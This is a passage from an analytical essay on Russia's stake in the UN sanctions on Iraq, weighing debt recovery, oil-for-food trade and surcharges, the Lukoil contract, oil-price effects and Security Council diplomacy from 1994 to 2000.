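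The Security Council cut the compensation share to 25 percent in December 2000, but it gave none of the difference to Iraq's old creditors. *Iraq: The Regime's Debt*, a Council on Foreign Relations briefing by Pan, reports that the commission had awarded $46 billion and paid nearly $18 billion by about the end of 2003. Russia had received nothing on its Soviet-era loans.

The compensation claims were much easier to enforce than ordinary loans because the UN took the money directly from oil revenue, and changing the arrangement required a new resolution that any permanent member could veto (Hinrichsen, 2020, *The Iraq sovereign debt restructuring*). An ordinary creditor had to persuade Iraq to pay or find Iraqi assets abroad to seize. Russia's seat on the Council did not help it collect, because the United States or Britain could block any proposal to pay old creditors from the account.

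### Promises to pay

In February 1996 an unnamed Russian official said Iraq had reaffirmed that it was ready to repay $7 billion as soon as the sanctions ended. The Jamestown Foundation's *Official Reconfirms $10 Billion in Iraqi-Russian Deals* reports that Iraq would pay in hard currency and oil under a preliminary agreement.

Iraq was offering, at once, at least ten times what Russia hoped to collect from all its debtors in a year. In 1997, Chubais hoped that Paris Club membership would raise those repayments to between $500 million and $700 million a year, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Joins Paris Club* (1997).

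Iraq probably could not have kept the promise. At the $19.10 a barrel that Jordan agreed to pay in 1997, $7 billion would have bought about 366 million barrels, or a million barrels a day for a year. That was more than a quarter of what Iraq could produce before the Gulf War, and its oil fields had since deteriorated. But like the Lukoil contract, the promise cost Iraq nothing while the sanctions lasted and gave Moscow another reason to want them lifted.

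In 2001, the United States was trying to win Russian support for smart sanctions on Iraq. David Mack, an American analyst at the Middle East Institute in Washington, suggested to RFE/RL that Iraq might repay some of its debt to Russia from the UN's escrow account while the sanctions stayed in place. He saw the payments as a possible inducement. Recknagel (2001), who reported the interview, put the debt at about $8 billion.

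The plan would have reversed Russia's financial interest in ending the sanctions. As Mack pointed out, if the UN had paid Russia out of the account, Russia would have wanted as much Iraqi oil money as possible to keep flowing through it. Russia would then also have had a reason to support tighter controls on smuggling.

Giving Russia a share of Iraq's oil revenue would have taken money from Iraqi civilians or Kuwaiti victims, and the United States would have had to defend using that money to pay for Soviet weapons. If Iraq had sold $10 billion of oil a year, a 5 percent share would have given Russia $500 million a year, and repaying $8 billion without interest would have taken 16 years. France, which had also sold Iraq arms on credit, could have asked for the same treatment. The Security Council never adopted the idea.

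### What the claim could have yielded

Russia was one of many creditors. Weiss puts Iraq's foreign debt after Saddam Hussein's fall at about $130 billion:

| Creditors | Debt |
|---|---|
| Paris Club governments, including Russia | $42.5 billion |
| Other governments, mainly in the Gulf | $67.4 billion |
| Banks, suppliers and other commercial creditors | $20 billion |
| International institutions | $0.5 billion |

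Iraq's total debt is uncertain. Paris Club's *Iraq Debt treatment* (2004) puts it at $120.2 billion, but Hinrichsen notes that Iraq regarded the wartime money from the Gulf states, around $40 billion, as grants. Iraq also owed about $28 billion in unpaid compensation at the end of 2003, with more claims still to be decided. Hinrichsen puts Iraq's obligations, including compensation, at $160 billion just before the invasion, more than 570 percent of its yearly output.

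If the sanctions had ended in 2002, Iraq would have had roughly $3.25 billion a year left for all its old creditors, including Russia, before spending anything on its army or on repairing its oil fields. This estimate assumes that Iraq would have earned $15 billion a year from oil, as it did in 1989. Compensation at 25 percent of that revenue would have taken $3.75 billion, and civilian imports would have cost another $8 billion, the Secretary-General's yearly figure from 1991.

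If Iraq had divided the $3.25 billion it had left each year among its creditors in proportion to their claims, Russia would have received about 6 percent, or $200 million a year, on its $8 billion claim. But $3.25 billion was only 2.5 percent of Iraq's total debt. At 5.7 percent interest, the rate consistent with Russia's figures, the debt would have grown every year even if Iraq had paid its creditors the full amount.

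The next table shows the value of four possible outcomes at the time sanctions are lifted. It uses the 12 percent discount rate from the Lukoil estimate and assumes equal yearly payments without further interest, starting a year later. The Paris Club row assumes that Iraq, as an oil-rich country, would have had to repay everything left after the 65 percent discount. Weiss explains that until 2003 the club cancelled debt only for the poorest countries and rescheduled it for others.

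| Outcome for a claim of $8 billion | Yearly payment | Total received | Value at lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq repays everything at once | None | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Iraq favours Russia and repays over 10 years | $800 million | $8 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Iraq pays all creditors equally for 20 years | $200 million | $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Paris Club discount, with the rest over 20 years | $140 million | $2.8 billion | $1.0 billion |

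The third outcome depends heavily on the price of oil. If Iraq's revenue had been $20 billion a year, Russia's equal share would have been about $430 million a year, worth $3.2 billion when sanctions were lifted. With revenue of $12 billion, the share would have been about $60 million a year, worth less than $500 million. If revenue had been the original $15 billion and Iraq had refused to repay the Gulf states' $40 billion, Russia would have received about $290 million a year.

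The US Treasury's valuation of its own claims supports the lower end of the range. According to Weiss, the Treasury estimated in 2004 that the $4.1 billion Iraq owed the United States had a market value of $360 million, or about 9 cents on the dollar. At the same rate, Russia's $8 billion would have been worth about $700 million. Investors might have paid somewhat more in the late 1990s, because by 2004 Iraq was at war and close to a large debt reduction.

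Russia's claim was therefore worth far more if Iraq's government wanted to favour Moscow. Repayment over ten years would have been worth three times as much as an equal share, though it would have taken a quarter of the money available for old debts. According to *Iraq Economic Data (1989-2003)*, Saddam Hussein's government had resisted Western attempts to reschedule its debts collectively because it expected better terms by negotiating with each country separately. It could also have used separate negotiations to reward Moscow. Other creditors would probably have objected, and commercial lenders could have sued to seize Iraqi oil shipments abroad. Russia had also accepted the Paris Club's principle of solidarity among creditors in 1997, which would have made an openly preferential deal awkward.

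## What Russia stood to gain and lose if sanctions ended

Russia could collect on its old loans, and Lukoil could make money from its Iraqi oil field, only after the sanctions ended. But many Russian companies were making money from Iraq while the sanctions were in place. Under the oil-for-food programme, Iraq chose its own customers and suppliers, and it favoured Russians. Ending the sanctions would have exposed these companies to competitors from other countries. It would also have helped Iraq produce more oil, which would have lowered the price of Russia's oil exports.

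### Russian trade under oil-for-food

Russian companies contracted to buy about $19.3 billion of Iraqi oil under the Oil-for-Food programme, about 30 percent of the $64.2 billion that Iraq sold. French companies came second with $4.4 billion. These figures come from *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), the last report of the Independent Inquiry Committee, the corruption inquiry led by Paul Volcker.

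In the first months Iraq would sell to almost anyone who could send a tanker. It sold to American companies in the hope of softening US policy, and when the policy did not change, it gave their share to Russian companies. From 1998 a council under the vice-president, Taha Yassin Ramadan, divided the oil for each six-month phase, and Saddam Hussein approved the final list. The council refused direct sales to American, British and Japanese companies. It favoured companies from Russia, France and China, the three permanent members of the Security Council that wanted the sanctions lifted.

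The Russian government helped divide Russia's share of the oil among companies. When Tatneft asked for more oil in March 1999, Iraq's deputy oil minister, Faiz Shaheen, replied that the Russian energy ministry had allotted the company none for that phase. Volcker's investigators also obtained a May 1999 list of proposed buyers with the ministry's seal and the minister's signature. Russian officials agreed that the ministry nominated companies, but denied that it divided the oil among them.

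The value of the goods Russia sold to Iraq is harder to establish. The Moscow Times' *A Relationship in Need of a Spark* put trade between the two countries at about $1 billion a year in 2002, while PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, put it at $4 billion for 2001. The higher figure probably includes Iraqi oil. Russian companies bought about $3 billion worth of that oil in an average year and resold much of it abroad. A British intelligence assessment quoted in *Development of UK strategy and options, late July to 14 September 2002*, part of Britain's official inquiry into the war, forecast that Russia would earn $2.5 billion from oil-for-food contracts in 2002.

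Nearly all these figures measure sales rather than profit, and Russia's estimate of its losses probably does too. In August 2000 the foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, told the UN Secretary-General that the sanctions had cost Russia more than $22.7 billion. He put trade with Iraq in the late 1980s at $2 billion a year, so ten years of lost sales would account for most of that sum.

### How an allocation became money

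An allocation was the right to buy a fixed quantity of Iraqi oil, usually 1 million to 10 million barrels, at a price the UN had approved. Iraq pressed for a price slightly below what the market would pay, which made the right valuable even to someone who had no tanker and knew nothing about oil. It worked in four steps:

1. Iraq allocated the oil to a company, a politician or a party.
2. The holder named a company to sign the contract with Iraq's state oil marketing organization.
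3. An international trader financed the purchase, paying the UN price into the escrow account.
4. The trader shipped the oil to its customers and paid the holder and the signing company a premium on each barrel.

Iraq could reward its friends this way without spending its own money. The premium came from the difference between the UN price and the market price, money that would otherwise have gone into the escrow account.

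Holders of Iraqi oil allocations usually earned between 3 and 30 cents a barrel, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Report on Oil Allocations Granted to the Russian Presidential Council* (2005). In 2000 Iraq allocated 14 million barrels to the "Russian Presidential Council", its name for the Russian president's staff. Bayoil, a Houston oil trader, shipped 8,009,014 of those barrels and paid premiums of 24 cents on each, or $1.92 million. At an assumed $25 a barrel, the oil cost about $200 million, so the premiums added roughly 1 percent.

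Volcker's figures for three of the largest Russian buyers imply average prices of $17 to $21 a barrel, so the $19.3 billion that Russian buyers spent would have bought about 1 billion barrels. At a profit of 3 to 30 cents a barrel, Russian companies and allocation holders would have earned roughly $30 million to $300 million over the whole programme, or about $5 million to $50 million a year.

The UN's oil overseers had to approve the price of oil sold under the programme, and Bayoil's payment records show premiums in cents. This is hard to reconcile with the far larger profits that some accounts suggest. PONARS Eurasia describes Iraqi oil as trading at two thirds of world prices, which would have been worth billions of dollars to Russian buyers. A discount of several dollars a barrel fits smuggled oil better. Iraq sold oil to Syria and Turkey outside the programme for about $6 a barrel less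 than the UN price, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team under Charles Duelfer that investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the invasion.

Selling goods to Iraq may well have been more profitable than trading its oil. If Russian companies sold $1 billion of goods a year and kept 5 to 20 percent as profit, they earned $50 million to $200 million a year. Those percentages are guesses, but Iraq was unusually lenient about prices. It often let suppliers charge more to cover the kickbacks it demanded, so the escrow account paid for the kickbacks as well as the goods.

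### Cash at the Moscow embassy

In the autumn of 2000 Iraq began to demand part of the oil premium. It charged buyers 10 cents a barrel, tried to raise this to 50 cents, and settled on 25 to 30 cents when they refused to pay. It later cut the charge to 15 cents and dropped it in the autumn of 2002. The surcharges broke the programme's rules and brought in $228.8 million.

More than $52 million of the surcharges passed through Iraq's embassy in Moscow between March 2001 and December 2002. Junior company employees brought the cash, and embassy staff counted it and wrote out three copies of a receipt. Diplomats then flew the money to Baghdad in red canvas bags, which Russian customs officers did not search.

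| Buyer | Oil bought under the programme | Surcharges paid through the embassy |
|---|---|---|
| Zarubezhneft | 168.4 million barrels | $7.9 million |
| Alfa Eco | 106.1 million barrels | $2.0 million |
| Lukoil and two subsidiaries | 93.4 million barrels | $1.1 million |
| Machinoimport | 86.9 million barrels | $1.5 million |
| ACTEC | 71.9 million barrels | $5.8 million |

Rosnefteimpex, a trading arm of the state oil company Rosneft, had a higher embassy total than any of these companies, at $9.0 million, and so did Emercom, at $8.9 million. Emercom is also the English short name of Russia's emergencies ministry, which had set up a subsidiary to trade Iraqi crude, according to the Minnesota Daily.

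The evidence for the payments is strong. Volcker's team obtained the Iraqi oil ministry's database of surcharges and checked it against bank records from Jordan and Lebanon, where buyers had made most of the payments not made in Moscow. For the payments in Moscow, the team had the embassy's receipts, which former embassy officials confirmed as genuine. Some receipts for the company Zangas carried the fax number that Zangas used when it wrote to the UN. The main gap is that the investigators could not get bank records of the cash being deposited in Baghdad.

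The source of the money is less certain. The Independent Inquiry Committee warned that a surcharge on a company's contract did not prove that the company had paid it or knew about it. Lukoil's Singapore subsidiary, for example, bought 3.7 million barrels and resold them to Bayoil for a fee of 3 cents a barrel, or $112,255. The surcharge on the same oil was $1,122,671, ten times as much, and Lukoil argued that its fee could not have covered it. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Report on Oil Allocations Granted to Vladimir Zhirinovsky* (2005) concluded that Bayoil had paid.

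### The named recipients

Iraqi records list Russian politicians and parties as well as oil companies. The total below for the Presidential Council comes from the Senate investigators, and the other three totals come from Volcker's inquiry.

| Name in Iraqi records | Oil allocated | Other evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 125.1 million barrels | A letter from its leader, Gennady Zyuganov, querying a cut in an allocation | Zyuganov did not reply to the inquiry |
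| Russian Presidential Council | 90 million barrels | Contracts and Bayoil's payments | Its head, Alexander Voloshin, denied receiving any oil |
| Vladimir Zhirinovsky and his Liberal Democratic Party | 73 million barrels | His letters, payments and a building | He denied receiving "a single cent" |
| Party of Peace and Unity | 55.5 million barrels | A letter signed by its leader, Sazhi Umalatova | She admitted asking for oil but denied getting any |

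The case against Zhirinovsky, a nationalist member of parliament, is the best documented. Between May and September 1999 Bayoil sent $1.68 million to a Liberian company, which passed almost exactly the same amount to an account in Cyprus. The name of Zhirinovsky's son, Igor Lebedev, was on the transfers. In 2002 Zhirinovsky offered Iraq a building in Moscow to settle unpaid surcharges, and the property register shows that Lebedev transferred the title to Iraq.

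The evidence against Voloshin is much weaker. The signature on a letter asking Iraq for oil in his name did not resemble his known signatures, and Volcker's team found no link between him and the company that bought the oil. Iraq listed only 5 million of the Presidential Council's 90 million barrels under his name and 80 million under Sergey Issakov, an airline executive whom the Senate investigators describe as Voloshin's friend. Bayoil paid most of the 2000 premium to offshore companies, and the Senate investigators could not identify the owner of one of them. The records do not prove that anyone on the president's staff was among those who profited from these allocations.

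Iraq's motive is clearer. Ramadan told the Senate investigators that the allocations were "compensation for support". Iraq usually asked for no specific favour, and holders often only had to speak in support of it. A former Iraqi official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations about one exception. According to the official, Russia threatened in the summer of 2000 to veto an American proposal against smuggling, and Saddam Hussein ordered his officials to reward the Russians with more oil and contracts.

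None of this proves that the oil changed anyone's position. Zyuganov and Zhirinovsky had their own political reasons to oppose the sanctions. RFE/RL (2005) reported Volcker as saying that Saddam Hussein favoured those who he felt, "rightly or wrongly", would help end the sanctions.

Russian officials rejected the findings. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said some of the documents carried forged signatures, according to the Associated Press. Lukoil's spokesman said he had never heard of the Singapore subsidiary, though Lukoil representatives had discussed its fee with the investigators eight months earlier. But in 2004 a source at one Russian oil company said that all the big oil companies had taken part, RFE/RL reported.

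### The price of Russia's own oil

Ending the sanctions would not have greatly increased the oil supply right away, because Iraq's legal sales no longer had a ceiling and were limited only by its worn-out fields. Production fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in mid-2000 to under 2 million in 2002, according to the Iraq Survey Group. But once sanctions ended, foreign companies could have invested in the fields, and Iraq hoped to reach 6 million barrels a day. The added oil would have competed with Russian exports, including any that Lukoil pumped from West Qurna-2.

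Russia exported about 4 million barrels of oil a day, so each $1 fall in the price would have cost its exporters and the state a combined $1.46 billion or so a year. Andrei Illarionov, President Putin's economic adviser, wrote in The Moscow Times' *Economic Policy vs. Oil Prices* that a $1 fall would cost the budget about $1.4 billion a year. Mikhail Delyagin, who directed a research institute in Moscow, put the budget's loss at only $300 million, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Oil and the Iraqi Factor*.

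Illarionov's figure implies that the state absorbed almost the whole loss, while Delyagin's implies that it absorbed about a fifth. Illarionov may also have counted taxes on oil and gas sold inside Russia. The true figure for exports alone was probably between the two.

Nobody knew how far the oil price would fall. The Moscow Times estimated that Russia might lose as much as $4 billion a year in export revenue, or about $2.70 a barrel at its export volumes. According to The National Interest's *Russia, An Energy Partnership and Iraq*, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, chairman of the oil company Yukos, feared that the United States would occupy Iraq and raise Iraqi output as fast as possible. Dawn's *Russia's vote at UN cost Iraq oil deal* reported that Lukoil's president, Vagit Alekperov, did not expect prices to collapse. However, his company had an interest in an Iraqi oil field to protect.

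According to the Global Policy Forum, Aleksei Arbatov, a senior member of the Russian parliament, warned in 2002 that "our budget will collapse" if a new Iraqi government sold oil without limits. Illarionov's numbers do not support this. A $5 fall in the price of a barrel would have cost the budget $7 billion, about a tenth of planned revenue for 2002, but revenue would still have been higher than the state expected to collect in 2001. The oil companies had more to fear from a very deep fall in prices. The journalists Dobbs and Glasser reported that most of them would stop making a profit at $13 a barrel.

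Illarionov even argued that cheap oil was good for Russia, and that each one-dollar fall in the price added about 0.9 percentage points to economic growth. His best evidence was the rapid industrial growth from September 1998 to April 1999, when oil cost about $10. But Russia had devalued the rouble in August 1998, which made imports more expensive and helped its own factories, so cheap oil may explain little of that growth.

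### Adding up the gains and losses

A simple formula brings these interests together:

**Net gain = D + (p × V) − T − O − W**

- **D** is the debt that Russia could expect to recover.
- **V** is the value of its contracts in Iraq, and **p** is the chance that Iraq would honour them.
- **T** is the profit from privileged trade that Russia would lose.
- **O** is the oil revenue that it would lose through lower prices.
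- **W** is the cost of quarrelling with Washington.

The table below applies the formula to the Russian state, which cast the vote. Amounts are discounted to the date sanctions end, at 12 percent a year as in the earlier estimates. Lost trade and lower oil prices start a year after that date and last ten years. The state receives 30 percent of company profits through taxes and shareholdings. That percentage, the chances of Iraq honouring the contract and the price falls are assumptions.

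| Term | Low case | High case | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt recovered (D) | +$1.0 billion | +$4.5 billion | Paris Club terms | Iraq favours Russia and repays over 10 years |
| State's share of the Lukoil contract (p × V) | +$0.1 billion | +$1.5 billion | 25% chance of $1.7 billion | 75% chance of $6.7 billion |
| State's share of lost trade (T) | −$0.4 billion | −$0.1 billion | Companies lose $250 million a year | Companies lose $55 million a year |
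| Lost oil revenue (O) | −$23.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | Price falls $3, at Illarionov's rate | Price falls $1, at Delyagin's rate |
| **Total before W** | **−$23.0 billion** | **+$4.2 billion** | | |

The oil price mattered more than everything else combined. Even with the high-case figures for the debt and the contract, a lasting fall of about 75 cents a barrel would have cancelled the state's gain if Illarionov's budget estimate was right, or a fall of about $3.50 if Delyagin's was.

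The low case is too pessimistic about timing, because Iraq would have needed years to raise its output. If the price did not start to fall until the sixth year, the state would lose $7.9 billion instead of $23.0 billion. The estimate also leaves out Russia's other projects in Iraq, because most were still under discussion.

There is no reliable estimate of what a quarrel with Washington would have cost Russia, but the formula gives a break-even point. In the high case, Russia's $4.2 billion gain would have disappeared if the quarrel cost the state more than about $750 million a year for ten years. Many in Moscow took this risk seriously. Oksana Antonenko, a Russia specialist at a London research institute, told Dawn before the war that Russia's first objective was to protect its relations with the United States.

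Pressing hard for an end to sanctions would have hurt Russia's relations with Washington immediately, while the gains would have come only if the United States and Britain gave way. With a 20 percent chance of success, the high-case gain had an expected value to the state of only about $0.8 billion. If the harm to relations with Washington exceeded that amount, Russia could expect to lose more than it gained from the campaign.

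### Who would have gained

The next table breaks down the same two cases by Russian interest, again leaving out any losses from a quarrel. Lukoil's state-owned partners held a small part of the contract.

| Interest | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Russian state | −$23.0 billion | +$4.2 billion |
| Lukoil and its partners, from West Qurna-2 | +$0.3 billion | +$3.5 billion |
| Oil middlemen and sellers of goods | −$1.0 billion | −$0.2 billion |
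| Russian oil exporters | −$1.0 billion | −$6.6 billion |

Exporters do worse in the high case because, in Delyagin's estimate, the state absorbs less of the fall in prices. Together these interests gain only about $1 billion in that case, even though Iraq repays the debt on generous terms and probably honours the contract.

Lukoil would have been the clearest winner, because it would have gained a field it could not otherwise use, though it would also have earned less on the oil it exported from Russia. The middlemen stood to lose. They included politicians who called for an end to the sanctions but held allocations that were valuable only because the UN controlled Iraq's oil sales. Iraq might have found other ways to reward them after the sanctions ended. According to Eurasia Insight (2002), Russian firms handled 40 percent of Iraq's legal oil exports in 2002, and some said that lifting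 the sanctions could reduce their earnings.

A larger oil-for-food programme was better for these companies than an end to sanctions. Russia helped to enlarge the programme in 2000 through a cut in Iraq's war compensation payments, which the Iraq Survey Group attributes to Moscow's insistence. The UN Compensation Commission estimated that the cut would give Iraq an extra $275 million in one six-month phase, and Iraq could spend that money with the suppliers it preferred.

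## Russian diplomacy to ease sanctions, 1994 to 2000

From 1994 Russia repeatedly asked the United States and the Security Council to lift the ban on Iraqi oil exports, but they never agreed. Russia vetoed no resolutions on Iraq in these years, but it won softer wording in several and more oil-for-food trade for the companies that already profited from it.

### Yeltsin's request to Clinton

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, gave the plainest statement of a financial motive at a dinner with President Bill Clinton outside Moscow on 13 January 1994, three years before Lukoil signed its contract. According to the American record, the Clinton Library's *President's Dinner with President Yeltsin* (1994), Yeltsin said that Iraq owed Russia over $6 billion and that Russia realistically hoped to get back $3 billion if Iraq could sell oil. He wanted Clinton's help in easing the limits on Iraqi oil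 exports, but not in ending the sanctions.

In 1994 Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, suggested a way to make this more acceptable. Russia had talked to Iraq about offsetting the debt, as it had done with India's, so that all the oil income would go to Russia and Iraq would gain nothing. David Mack suggested a similar idea in 2001, which was to repay Russia from the UN's escrow account.

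Clinton replied that oil prices were already low and that more Iraqi oil would hurt Russia. His Treasury secretary, Lloyd Bentsen, added that Russia would lose more on its own oil sales than it would gain from Iraq repaying its debt. Yeltsin said his government had done the calculation and found the opposite. Neither side gave figures, but Bentsen was probably right. At the 4 million barrels a day that Russia later exported, a $1 fall in the price would have cost it $3 billion in about two years. Clinton also objected that Iraq was not obeying UN resolutions, which Yeltsin partly conceded. The Americans made no concessions in the discussion.

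In a private request to Clinton, Yeltsin said that the sanctions on Iraq were "not just a political question" for Russia. He may have stressed Russia's financial interest because Clinton wanted its economy to recover, but a private request is still better evidence of motive than a speech.

### Kozyrev in Baghdad, October 1994

In October 1994 Iraq moved troops towards Kuwait, and Kozyrev flew to Baghdad to defuse the crisis. He met Saddam Hussein on 13 October. The two countries' UN envoys, Hamdoon and Sidorov (1994), in *Letter dated 14 October 1994*, sent the Security Council the communiqué from the meeting, which set out three steps:

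1. Iraq would officially recognize Kuwait's sovereignty and borders.
2. Russia would then support the start of long-term weapons monitoring, with a test period of no more than six months.
3. After the test, the Council would decide on ending the ban on Iraqi exports "without imposing further conditions".

On 15 October Russia voted with the rest of the Council for resolution 949, which condemned the troop movements. Two days later Kozyrev presented his plan in person. The UN Security Council's *3439th Meeting* (1994) records him saying that monitoring could begin in about a month and a decision on the oil embargo could follow about six months later, around May 1995. He also urged the Council to set the terms for ending sanctions whenever it imposed them, which Moscow had not insisted on in 1990 or 1991.

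The plan failed. According to The Independent, Britain's ambassador, Sir David Hannay, told the Council that it was harder to trust Iraq if the embargo ended while Saddam Hussein remained president. Inspectors could not resolve that objection. Iraq's offer to recognize Kuwait was also overdue. Oil & Gas Journal's *MEES* (1994) had reported a few days before the trip that the Council had already agreed recognition must come before any test period.

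Iraq recognized Kuwait in November. Kozyrev then asked the Council to lift the blockade "step by step", according to The Moscow Times' *Kozyrev*, but the oil ban stayed. Russia had obtained a real concession from Iraq, mainly for Kuwait's benefit, but could not persuade the United States and Britain to ease sanctions in return.

Some critics alleged that Kozyrev had gone to Baghdad to recover Russia's $7 billion. Viktor Posuvalyuk, the head of the Foreign Ministry's Middle East department, who had travelled with him, denied it. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies Iraq 'Deal'*, he says that the two sides "never touched upon the problem of debts" because they had more urgent problems. This is believable, since Iraqi troops were near the border and Saddam Hussein could not release the oil money anyway. But Posuvalyuk was describing only the talks in Baghdad. Kozyrev came home with a plan to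 free Iraq's oil exports, which Yeltsin had wanted nine months earlier so that Iraq could pay Russia.

### From the 1996 deals to the Lukoil contract

Yevgeny Primakov, an expert on the Arab world with long ties to Saddam Hussein, replaced Kozyrev as foreign minister in January 1996. The next month a Russian official confirmed that Russia had concluded deals with Iraq worth about $10 billion, all to start once the sanctions ended. According to the Jamestown Foundation, most were in oil and energy, but they also included power stations, methanol factories and a steel plant able to make 2 million tons a year.

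The total is somewhat doubtful. A week earlier, Russia's energy ministry and Zarubezhneft, the state oil company, had dismissed Iraqi reports of the deals' value. In late 1997 most of Russia's oil projects in Iraq were still only under discussion. Still, the announcement gave Russian builders and manufacturers, as well as oil companies, reason to hope they would benefit from an end to sanctions.

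Lukoil signed for West Qurna-2 in March 1997, and Iraq ratified the contract on 6 May. Three days later Primakov met Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister. Primakov's ministry then urged the UN to consider speeding up the removal of sanctions and to extend the oil-for-food programme by six months, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Lines Up with Baghdad on UN Sanctions* (1997). The timing suggests a link between the contract and the meeting, but the programme was due to expire on 7 June, so the two men had reason to meet anyway.

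In June 1997 the United States wanted to ban some Iraqi officials from travelling, to punish Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors. Clinton raised this with Yeltsin in Denver on 20 June. The White House's *Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997) records Yeltsin saying that Russia could accept a warning but no new action. Primakov ruled out sanctions of any kind. The next day the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1115, which threatened additional measures but imposed none, as Yeltsin had wanted.

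Yeltsin congratulated Clinton in Denver on settling the terms of Russia's entry to the Paris Club. As a creditor, Russia therefore had reason both to press for Iraqi oil sales and to stay on good terms with Washington.

### Resolution 1134 and Primakov's bargain

The proposed travel ban came back in October 1997. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, got the sponsors of draft resolution 1134 to acknowledge the inspectors' progress and postpone the ban, according to the UN Security Council's *3826th Meeting* (1997). They would not mention a favourable report on Iraq's nuclear disarmament, and they kept a paragraph on listing the officials to be banned, which Lavrov thought improper before the Council had decided to ban anyone. On 23 October Russia abstained with China, Egypt, France and Kenya, and the resolution passed with ten votes.

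In the same resolution the Council postponed its next sanctions review until April 1998. Russia, which was owed money by Iraq, could have kept the reviews going with a veto. It gave up little by letting the postponement pass, because it could not have won a review without American consent.

On 29 October Iraq barred American members of the inspection team. Russia then voted for the travel ban it had refused in June. The UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1137 (1997)* (1997) imposed the ban on 12 November, with fifteen votes in favour and none against. According to Inter Press Service, the sponsors had removed a threat of "serious consequences" after Russia, France, China and Egypt objected. In exchange for accepting the ban, Russia had kept out language that Washington might have used to justify an attack.

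On 14 November the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, declared that Iraq had met practically all the UN's demands and called on Yeltsin to press the Security Council on lifting the sanctions (RFE/RL (1997)). The opposition dominated the Duma, so the resolution is poor evidence of what the government wanted.

Yeltsin had meanwhile sent Saddam Hussein a plan for ending the crisis, and Aziz brought a favourable answer to Moscow on 18 November. Iraq agreed to readmit the inspectors, including the Americans. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, Russia promised in return to "actively contribute" to "a quick lifting of the sanctions", particularly the oil ban. Primakov, however, warned Iraq not to expect economic sanctions to end until it had closed its chemical and biological weapons programmes. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, thanked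 Primakov by name in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome of Diplomatic Efforts on Iraq* (1997).

Yeltsin tried to keep the promise within days. In a call on 22 November, recorded in the White House's *Telephone Conversation with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997), he asked Clinton for "just a small concession" to Iraq in the Council. He suggested listing the disarmament issues Iraq had settled and lifting part of the embargo on that basis. Clinton said the inspectors should judge what Iraq had settled, and offered only more humanitarian relief if Iraq cooperated. The Council raised the limit on oil-for-food sales in February 1998, which gave Russian traders more oil to buy but did not help Lukoil or get Russia's loans repaid.

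Russia kept trying to ease the sanctions in 1998, but asked for less. In late April it proposed a resolution to close the file on Iraq's nuclear weapons, and France and China backed it. The United States strongly opposed the draft, and the Council set it aside on 27 April, the Jamestown Foundation reported. Closing the file would have left the United States with fewer grounds for keeping the oil ban, though it would not have ended the ban.

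### The bombing of December 1998

In early December 1998 Russian leaders again called for a quick review of Iraq's disarmament and an end to sanctions. On 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes on Iraq, after the chief inspector reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully.

Russia's delegate told the Council that the strikes were an "unprovoked act of force" that violated the UN Charter, according to a United Nations (1999) summary. Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London. The Duma condemned the strikes as "international terrorism" by 394 votes to 1 (Sokov, 1998, *Russian Reaction, Day Two*). It also put off a vote on START II, a treaty with the United States to cut nuclear weapons (Cerniello, *Duma Drafts Resolution Then Postpones Vote on START II*).

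The Jamestown Foundation thought the Duma would probably go on to call for Russia to withdraw from the sanctions. Such a resolution could have embarrassed the government, but it would not have released Russia from its obligations. Kozyrev had told the Security Council in 1994 that only the Council could repeal its own decisions, and his successors did not act against that principle.

Yeltsin was angry but still sought Clinton's help. In a call on 30 December 1998, he said that "not just the person of Saddam Hussein but our relations with the U.S." were at stake, then asked for the support Clinton had promised in Russia's talks with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The White House's *Telephone Conversation with Russian President Yeltsin* (1998) contains no request to lift the sanctions and no mention of Iraq's debt or Lukoil. Clinton offered to help with the IMF if Russia carried out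 enough reforms, and said that better legal protection for investors could bring "billions and billions" of dollars into Russia's energy industry. Russia had defaulted on part of its debt that August and needed Western money soon. Money from Iraq could come only after a UN vote to ease the sanctions, which Russia did not have the support to win.

### Resolution 1284

The inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing and did not return, and the Council spent 1999 arguing over what should replace them. Russia proposed a draft in April, which other members blocked, and another in June with France and China. Britain's draft came to a vote on 17 December. In the UN Security Council's *4084th Meeting* (1999), Lavrov lists the changes Russia and its allies had won from the sponsors.

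Two of the changes were mainly about force. The sponsors dropped a demand for Iraq's "full cooperation", a phrase that Lavrov blamed for giving the United States and Britain a pretext for bombing. They also clarified a reference to the Council's enforcement powers so that no state could cite it as permission to attack. The other two changes concerned sanctions. Iraq would have to show progress on the remaining disarmament tasks, rather than virtually complete them, before the Council suspended the sanctions. The sponsors also removed wording on financial controls which, in Lavrov's view, would have continued the sanctions under another name.

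Russia abstained with China, France and Malaysia, and the resolution passed with eleven votes. Lavrov said that because of these changes Russia would not block the resolution, but that it felt no duty to help impose the measure on Iraq by force.

The traders gained at once, because the Council removed the ceiling on Iraqi oil sales. Lukoil gained less. Argentina's delegate pointed out that before any suspension of sanctions, the Council would have to approve the new inspectors' work programme and agree on a system of financial monitoring. The United States could refuse its consent at either point. Even if both were approved, the Council would only have suspended the sanctions and would have had to keep renewing the suspension. An oil company could hardly spend several years building wells and pipelines on that basis. Russia might have had more success with its old loans, since Iraq could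 have made a payment during even a short suspension, if the financial rules allowed it. This was not tested, because Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors until 2002.

### The flights of 2000

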